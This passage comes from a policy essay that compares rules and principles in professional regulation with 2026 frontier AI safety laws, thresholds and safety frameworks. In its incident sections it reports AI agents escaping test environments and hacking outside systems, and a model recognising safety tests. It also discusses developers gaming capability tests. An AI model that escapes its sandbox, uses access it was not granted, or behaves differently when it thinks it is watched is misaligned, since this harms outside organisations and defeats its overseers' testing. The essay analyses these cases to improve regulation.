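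Principles may help the defence once a case reaches a jury. Kadous and Mercer (2011) gave mock juries a case in which an auditor had allowed aggressive accounting. Most juries found against the auditor when the accounting broke a precise standard, but for the auditor when the standard was imprecise. The two studies are compatible because one examines which accounting issues shareholders raise and the other examines how juries decide. But Kadous and Mercer studied only auditors, and Lim and Cheng found little research on verdicts against companies or their directors. Most real cases also end in dismissal or settlement without a jury.

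### What a supervisor of principles needs

A supervisor needs information that firms have not selected for it. When the Financial Services Authority (FSA) examined banks' balance sheets during the 2008–09 rescues, it found that they had put significantly different values on similar assets, which nobody could have learned from one bank's papers alone. A supervisor also needs to know what its own staff are doing. Black explains that the FSA's leaders believed Northern Rock was being closely supervised when it was not. The FSA later required its risk division to approve every supervisory plan.

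Expert supervision is expensive. The FSA set out to hire 280 more supervisors and specialists, an increase of about 30%, and began testing its existing supervisors. It also started interviewing candidates for important posts at the firms it regulated, and rejected 25 of the 332 it interviewed between October 2008 and January 2010. Previously, it had mostly checked whether candidates had a record of misconduct. Supervisors of AI developers would also find expertise expensive, since they would compete with those companies for the same experts.

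The supervisor must be able to correct a firm before the harm occurs, for example by making a bank hold more capital or an insurer stop selling a product. Penalties must also be large enough to matter. In 2010, the FSA moved to fines of up to 20% of a firm's revenue from the business concerned, and up to 40% of the pay of a responsible individual. Black points out that these powers may depend on the text containing a principle. A regulator with only rules has no grounds to penalize a firm that has evaded their purpose without breaking any of them.

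Independence is the hardest of these to secure by law. The FSA was formally independent of the government and was funded by fees on the firms it regulated, but the political fear of losing business to New York still influenced how it treated banks. A bright-line rule can help a supervisor resist such pressure, just as it helps auditors resist pressure from their clients.

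## How specific are today's frontier AI safety requirements?

Frontier AI laws use bright lines to settle which developers they cover and how soon a developer must report an accident. They mostly leave developers to judge how much risk is acceptable. Four laws matter most:

- The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
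- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both resemble California's law.

All four mix rules and principles, so it is more informative to sort them by clause than by law:

| Clause | Example | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | California: developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Bright lines |
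| What to assess | EU code: four named risks, with much of the method left to the developer | Mixed |
| What risk is acceptable | EU code: the developer sets its own criteria and justifies them | Principle |
| When to report an incident | New York: within 72 hours | Bright line |
| Who checks | Illinois: an independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Rule on timing, judgement on content |

### Coverage and deadlines

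In California, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A July 2025 draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

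All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework. For example, a start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earn only $50 million in its first year. It would have to publish the report but not the framework, although its model may be as dangerous as a larger company's.

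Reporting deadlines are just as exact. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

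But a precise deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. The hack was probably not covered because the statute counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, but it also has conditions. The injury test is easy to apply, but it probably excluded the kind of early warning that incident reports should provide.

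OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### How much risk is acceptable?

SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for harm but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a disaster with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, which include expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and escape from the control of the developer or user, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

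Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of such a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The law has no threshold for deciding whether either figure is too high. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. By contrast, official guidance on large aircraft turns "extremely improbable" into a numerical failure rate.

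The EU code goes further on assessment. Its signatories must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable levels of risk for their models, leave a safety margin, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, but each signatory chooses its own levels and margin.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common kind of test in which novices attempt a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 24% succeed with it, the developer has measured an increase of 14 percentage points, but it cannot tell from any of the four laws whether it may release the model.

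There are good reasons for this caution. Nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to estimate their probability well, and a legal maximum of, say, 1 in 10,000 a year could encourage developers to produce a reassuring number. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

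The bargain works least well where there is little checking. A developer that stands to earn billions from a release also decides what risk the public should bear, and principles have a poor record under a passive supervisor. In November 2026, California's governor released an expert-advised report that recommends the state set baseline standards instead (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

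### Why the laws count computing operations

A compute threshold applies duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers estimate the total for a typical language model as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to adjust the model. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶.

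Both numbers date from 2023. European negotiators chose 10²⁵ to cover the most advanced models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶, which probably no existing model had reached, so that developers would have to report on the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same 10²⁶ figure that September.

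Compute has advantages as a test. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model can do. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's technology department to review the definitions each year, aiming for tests that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Early and simple application is close to Diver's clarity and ease of application.

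The third is harder to achieve because companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it from prices, chips and speed. One forum commenter guessed that a Claude Opus model took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but lowered the estimate after its developer, Anthropic, released new information.

### How the thresholds aged

That information came from Anthropic's chief science officer. Jared Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. It would be easy to conclude that California's law no longer covers the leading models, but that depends on how each law counts:

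- California adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good answers.
- The EU counts all computing meant to improve the model before release. The Act's preamble includes the generation of synthetic training data, which California's list doesn't mention.
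- New York also uses 10²⁶. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have caught some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model too, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.
- Illinois largely follows California's template.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from Anthropic, Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It is therefore fairly comparable to California's count, provided that Anthropic also included the compute carried forward from earlier models. For example, if a company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ to make a new version, California counts 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over its threshold. A company that counted only the new training would report less than a third of that total.

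Even if Kaplan's count matches the law's, SB 53 still covers Anthropic. Kaplan wrote "most" models, not all, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thinks that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. Training one model above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so it would not require one for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable. A well-funded competitor that used similar methods and always stayed below 10²⁶ would have no duties under the law.

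The EU's lower threshold still covers models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. This makes the EU's coverage less predictable than California's, but it lets the EU exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes and add ones that it wrongly leaves out.

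As technology improves, fixed thresholds start to miss some highly capable models and include others that are no longer near the frontier. If a certain capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today and training methods become three times as efficient each year, it will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, barely above the EU's threshold. After three years, it will take 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Cheaper chips also let more developers train models above the thresholds. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, compared with a handful when negotiators chose that number.

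This explains much of the argument over a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that leading models use about 10²⁷, so a threshold 100 times lower would burden small developers and favour rich ones. EconoTimes reported his remarks in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, two days before Kaplan published his figures. If some frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, the proposed threshold is much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. He may still be right about the cost to smaller companies, which a revenue test like California's could reduce.

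A measure of the first stage of training alone would be even less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits using measures that include pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before later training. Kaplan replied that three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Accountants saw the same kind of substitution when companies replaced fixed rents with variable ones.

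California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Governor Newsom had made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, yet he signed SB 53 with the same 10²⁶ compute threshold.

Correcting the threshold may take a while. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions, but the final law leaves this to the legislature, with advice from the technology department. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament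 or the member states object.

### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

The laws don't specify how much risk is acceptable, so most of the detail is in the companies' own safety frameworks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, uses national and international standards, protects unreleased models from theft and governs its internal use of those models. In effect, the companies write the interpretive guidance for the law that regulates them.

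SB 53 also makes a large developer's own framework enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. If a company's framework commits it not to release a model that raises novices' success rate by more than ten percentage points, releasing one that raises it by 11 would be a breach. If the commitment is to "appropriate safeguards", a breach is hard to prove. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the questions California still has to settle.

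AI companies' safety frameworks contain both fixed triggers and judgement. The main ones name dangerous capabilities in advance and say that the company will add safeguards when a model reaches them. They differ in how precisely they describe these thresholds, especially for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* set one threshold at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred more loosely to progress that accelerates substantially compared with historical rates. Even OpenAI's more precise threshold requires someone to judge what counts as a generation.

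Anthropic's policy has a threshold of this kind for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already concluded in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the filing, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

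A threshold that depends on what a company expects lets it prepare before the danger arrives, but is also easy for the company to interpret in its own favour. As with the accounting test of whether a software project will "probably" succeed, an outsider has to challenge a forecast made by people with an interest in the answer. The timing doesn't prove that METR's findings prompted Anthropic's statement, but the findings gave the public a second opinion on a judgement the company would otherwise have made alone.

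The public can't fully check that opinion either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

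### Does the EU's research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

The OpenAI agent's escape is also testing the limits of the EU's law. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

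According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to such tests at all. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test seems to fit that description.

Other parts of the Act suggest that it does cover some activity before release. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If Article 2(8) excluded everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is clearly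 acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well.

The answer may depend on which model was involved. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, it would have a harder time arguing that the exemption applied. If the model was unreleased, the Commission might have to argue that a duty to manage risks from development overrides an exemption for development. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December 2026 and could open formal investigations that month.

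The lawmakers made the exemption because they reasonably didn't want to regulate every experiment in a university or company. But AI agents can now cause harm during an experiment. The California governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. California's law avoids the EU's problem because it explicitly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, but its injury test produced a similar gap.

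### Technical standards and bills in Congress

Formal technical standards could eventually supply some of the missing detail. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, which is a form of safe harbour. In 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and their draft on quality management didn't go out for public comment until October 2025. A month later, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the standards weren't ready.

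Those standards concern high-risk uses, not general-purpose models. Until a European standard for such models exists, developers can rely on the code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance another way, much like a builder in New Zealand who proposes an alternative solution.

The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation should set up policies, responsibilities and reviews for its use of AI, and an auditor can certify that the organisation has done so. It doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so SB 53's requirement that developers explain their use of international standards does little to define acceptable risk.

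The US Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own successors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares that bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but Trahan's bill would set no binding federal safety standards.

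Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These figures match California's definition of a catastrophe. The government would also have to persuade a court that the danger was imminent, so a judge would have to decide whether the harm was likely enough, since the figures specify only its size.

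## How should frontier AI safety standards be drafted in light of this record?

Current laws don't define how much risk is acceptable for frontier AI developers, so the next drafters have to decide how much to specify now. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding detail in stages. Legislators would begin with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent evaluators would closely oversee how developers apply them, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would urgently build the expertise to judge the results. The requirements would probably become more specific as good practice emerged.

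They proposed making some requirements more specific than others. For each of nine safety practices, they asked how well people understand the risk, whether a particular action would clearly reduce it, and who knows enough to write the details. They concluded that duties to report information about models can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it.

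But they would keep the duty to test for dangerous capabilities general, even in voluntary standards. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. Each company knows best which of these methods work on its own models.

### Seven assumptions

One abstract of *From Principles to Rules* names only three of the proposal's assumptions and doesn't mention outside evaluators. The full chapter lists seven, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong:

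- Risks are poorly understood and change quickly. This is still largely true, and New Zealand's leaking houses show how badly people can misjudge a new system before it has had time to fail. It is less true of hacking. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a government benchmark of dangerous cyber abilities, which Just Security describes as a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, though the order leaves the reviews voluntary.
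- Many safety practices are immature. Developers now have some experience with tests such as the biology trials with novices, but they have no agreed pass mark. The American crypto standard suggests that a narrow rule can still fix the clearest problem while the rest waits.
- Developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They probably are, since they have the models, the money and many of the researchers. But the companies that made Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation also knew their products best, and they concealed what they knew.
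- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. This is true, but Schuett and colleagues can't say which form it favours, because a company might abuse the freedom of a principle or game a rule.
- Regulators lack expertise and information. In the United States this is so true that it threatens the whole plan. The head of the government's AI testing centre resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. By November the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) describes.
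- Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. This is the most doubtful assumption. Judging a safety case is usually easier than inventing one, but the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft didn't stop a very bad one. Auditors working under vague standards often gave way because they couldn't prove their clients wrong.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty. The largest ones can, just as large English law firms coped better than sole practitioners. But their customers bear some of the cost if a regulator's unexpected decision takes a model off the market.

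A regulator that knows too little to write good rules may also know too little to reject a bad safety case. Schuett and colleagues propose relying on outside experts until governments have enough of their own. The Northern Rock case suggests that, in the meantime, each company will largely decide for itself what a principle means. A few bright-line rules may therefore be most useful at the start, although that is when Schuett and colleagues want the fewest rules.

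### Starting with rules

US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules written by their own experts. From the 1990s they moved towards principles, because the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979 and had come to seem too burdensome.

Those who want AI safety standards to start with rules have good arguments. A weak regulator can see that a company has skipped a required test or exceeded a limit, even if it can't judge a long argument about safety. Rules also make it harder for a company under commercial pressure to persuade itself that a release is acceptable. And they needn't be permanent, as the nuclear case shows. Schuett and colleagues mention several possible rules, including a list of forbidden capabilities and a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

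But the nuclear regulators at first knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the US military had developed it. AI regulators know less than AI companies do. Schuett and colleagues think a rules-first approach might be preferable if adequate safety measures existed, if people outside the companies could improve them about as well as the companies could, and if legal certainty were a main goal. They don't think these conditions are met yet, although they accept that some requirements are ready to become rules.

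### A fixed procedure for blocking a model

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to set binding minimum standards and follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls principles necessary but insufficient. ARI argues that all three top companies have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

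ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator update the minimum standards on a fixed cycle and never let safety margins fall. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually do some of the compliance checks, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

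In an emergency, named senior officials could order an immediate halt to a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Events in June 2026 are the best argument for such a procedure. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Under ARI's plan, the order would have lapsed on 15 June unless the government had gone to court.

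The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato also dislikes formal approval systems because it expects them to lead to favouritism and to regulators serving the industry they oversee. But it thinks the informal system may be worse, because a formal one at least requires regulators to give public reasons and allow appeals. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also calls the arrangement a licensing regime in practice, although the June executive order expressly said it did not create one.

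ARI's plan is much more specific about procedure than about its standard of safety. The regulator would still have to decide what makes a framework adequate, so the plan needs an expert agency, which the United States lacks. The ban on lowering safety margins would stop companies from gradually weakening their commitments, but it could also make regulators reluctant to drop a test that no longer measures anything useful.

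### Supervisors with wide discretion

Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff and demand changes before anything has gone wrong. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving AI supervisors similar powers. The law would forbid companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could start with informal advice, then delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious danger.

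The main attraction of assigning supervisors to each developer is that they could learn about a capability while it was still inside the company and act without waiting for a new rule. It would also be affordable because there are few developers. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people.

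Wills accepts that supervisors may act arbitrarily, obstruct useful products, become targets for hackers, or defer too much to companies that could later hire them at higher salaries. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he therefore argues that supervision should be used only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim. The Financial Services Authority's record supports both his hopes and his worries, since the agency supervised banks leniently before the financial crisis and closely after it.

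The June restrictions aren't a fair test of Wills's model. Officials relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation, according to Cato, whereas Wills's supervisors would have continuous access to the company. But the episode shows what wide discretion can look like without public criteria. The government then approved a limited set of organisations for access to new models and never published how it chose them, according to Tech Policy Press. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the testing framework finalised in August was still unpublished.

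Other critics worry more about weak requirements than about arbitrary ones. Chatham House notes that the June order asked companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law. This fits the prediction that a few large firms will shift the meaning of a principle towards what they already do. The same can happen to rules if legislators copy them from the companies. The testing centre's independence is also in doubt because its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

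### How AI developers differ from professions

The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. This favours principles, because few companies need an answer about what a principle requires, and a supervisor can get to know each one. It also makes it easier to define which companies must comply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover large developers instead of particular models. But a large developer can also build first so that a later correction looks too expensive, as the single bank did in the model by Kotowski and colleagues. Rules should therefore set when developers must test, even if the choice of test is left to judgement.

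A judge can fine the lawyer who signed a brief, and a medical board can stop a doctor from practising. AI researchers don't need a licence, and a company can spread a decision about a model among dozens of people. These differences favour a specific rule about who is responsible. ARI would make each developer name an officer to maintain and carry out its safety framework. Investigators could then question that person, although the officer would have no professional licence to lose.

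Accountants had decades to learn the lease tests, while AI capabilities can change within months. This favours governing testing methods by principles, or by rules that a regulator can replace quickly. Other rules, such as a deadline for reporting an accident, can last for years however models change.

Some harm from AI may be irreversible. Courts can make a company correct its accounts or pay back customers, but they can't undo a pandemic. Rules are better than principles for preventing such harm because they settle, before a company acts, what it must do. A principle can offer similar protection if the company has to convince a regulator that it has met the principle before it goes ahead, as an aircraft manufacturer does.

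Models may also behave differently when tested. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, a model might learn to recognise a test without anyone at the company intending it. Fixed, well-known tests are the most vulnerable to this, which favours setting an objective and supporting it with varied, secret tests. The problem remains however the standard is worded, because a sincere developer could unknowingly present misleading evidence.

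### Is a nine-month rule worth writing?

Suppose that five developers each decide eight times a year whether they have tested a model well enough, or 40 times in all. A detailed rule costs $2 million to write and saves $50,000 per decision in advice, negotiation and officials' time. If the technology makes it useless after nine months, it saves:

40 × $50,000 × 0.75 = $1.5 million

That is $500,000 less than the rule cost. The rule would have to last a year to break even, so a principle is cheaper. These figures are only illustrative, but with so few developers, a short-lived rule must save a lot per decision to recover its cost.

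Lower revision costs improve the result. If each update costs $500,000, the second nine-month version saves $1 million more than it costs, and the two versions together save $500,000 more than they cost.

The harm from a single undetected failure can matter far more than any of these factors. Suppose one missed capability would cause $1 billion of damage, the amount in California's definition of a catastrophe. The original $500,000 shortfall is 0.05% of that, so the rule is worth writing if it cuts the chance of such a failure during its nine months from 1% to below 0.95%.

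The same arithmetic can count against the rule. If companies trust an outdated test and the chance rises to 1.05%, the expected loss from having the rule doubles to $1 million. With $100 billion at stake, raising or lowering the chance by one in 200,000 would outweigh the drafting costs. The choice then depends on which wording leads companies to find more of the dangerous capabilities, and nobody has data precise enough to detect such small differences.

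### One requirement drafted three ways

A duty to test for dangerous capabilities could be a principle:

> A developer must test each frontier model thoroughly enough to find capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and must control them before using or releasing the model.

A developer could technically meet a requirement to test "thoroughly" by asking the model a few dangerous questions, recording its refusals and writing a long report. To check the developer's work, an auditor would have to repeat some of the tests with better tools and more time. If the developer reported that the model completed 10% of the dangerous tasks and the auditor got it to complete 40%, the original tests were clearly too weak. If the auditor got it to complete 14%, the developer and auditor could argue for months about what "thoroughly" means.

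Written as a rule, the duty is much easier to check:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must test it on 200 tasks drawn at random from the regulator's secret collection. It must not release a model that passes more than 40.

An auditor can compare the score with the limit and confirm that the company tested the same model it released. But the rule doesn't limit how many times the company may run the test. A model that can do 22% of the tasks in the collection would pass an average of 44 per draw, but by luck it would pass 40 or fewer in about 28% of draws. A company that takes three draws and reports the lowest score would have about a 62% chance of being allowed to release the model. The company could also train the model to refuse these tasks without removing the underlying ability. The rule also doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally.

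An objective with a safe harbour might look like this:

> A developer must find and control capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe before using or releasing a frontier model. The regulator will accept testing that follows the current official protocol, unless there is reason to believe the protocol misses a danger in that model. A developer may use another method if it shows that the method finds at least as much.

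The protocol could include the 200 tasks, require companies to report every attempt, and make them test a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse. The regulator could replace the protocol without changing the objective. A developer might still comply only in form by following the protocol and discouraging its staff from looking for anything else.

An auditor would check the protocol first, then read internal test results and interview safety staff to find out whether the company had ignored a warning. If the company used its own method instead of the protocol's, the auditor could test both on a model with a known dangerous skill to see which detects it.

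This wording has the best support from the professions, because engineers have long combined goals with accepted methods. It also risks repeating the mistake made at Grenfell, where people treated the guidance as the whole duty. The exception for known dangers is meant to prevent that, but it works only if someone looks for those dangers. ARI opposes any safe harbour from liability. The one drafted here would protect a developer only from the regulator's penalties for poor testing, so people harmed by a model could still sue.

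### Devices for keeping a standard current

Drafters can also add devices that make a standard easier to update or harder to evade. The professions have tried all five in the table, but no frontier AI law has been in force long enough to test them on developers.

| Device | Evidence from the professions | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | The US drug agency extended its temporary telehealth rules four times | Partly, with repeated delays |
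| Review after incidents | Massachusetts regulated boilers after factory explosions; England banned combustible cladding after Grenfell | Often used, usually after deaths |
| Fast interpretive panel | An American accounting task force has settled narrow questions since 1984 | The longest record |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Auditors let most restructured deals pass, even when a standard warned that its criteria didn't fit every case | Weak without enforcement |
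| Published reasons | Ethics opinions and accounting decisions guide later cases | Effect on compliance untested |

It is safer to put an expiry date on a protocol than on the duty behind it. If the regulator fails to replace an expired protocol, developers lose their safe harbour but still have to find dangerous capabilities. ARI would end its whole system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is long enough for 12 nine-month rules, so this expiry date would do little to keep tests current. A deadlocked Congress could also let every duty lapse at once.

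Near misses should trigger reviews, because waiting for a disaster is unacceptable if the harm can't be undone. If an agent escapes from a test, there should be a review even if nobody was hurt. The regulator should also have to publish a decision by a fixed date. The British government had alarming results from cladding tests in 2001 but left the guidance unchanged.

An interpretive panel needs the power to take up questions on its own initiative, because most of the six-year delay over American crypto accounting came before the standard-setters began work. The panel would also need members who don't work for the developers, and they are hard to find in such a small industry. If it answered every question, it could produce something like the hundreds of pages of guidance on derivatives, so its answers should expire along with the protocol they interpret.

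An anti-avoidance clause could forbid a developer to arrange its tests mainly to get a favourable result. This would catch a company that runs a test three times and reports the lowest score. However, the regulator would have to prove the company's purpose, and the accounting record suggests that reviewers avoid arguing about purpose when the wording of a rule seems to favour the company. Still, the British banks' defeat in court over payment protection insurance shows that a determined regulator can enforce a general clause.

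If the regulator published its reasons, it would help other developers predict its next decision and let outsiders see whether it treats companies alike. Some evidence would have to stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could be dangerous. The regulator could publish its criteria and conclusions and show the rest to a judge in private. Outsiders would then have to take part of the reasoning on trust, as they do with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.
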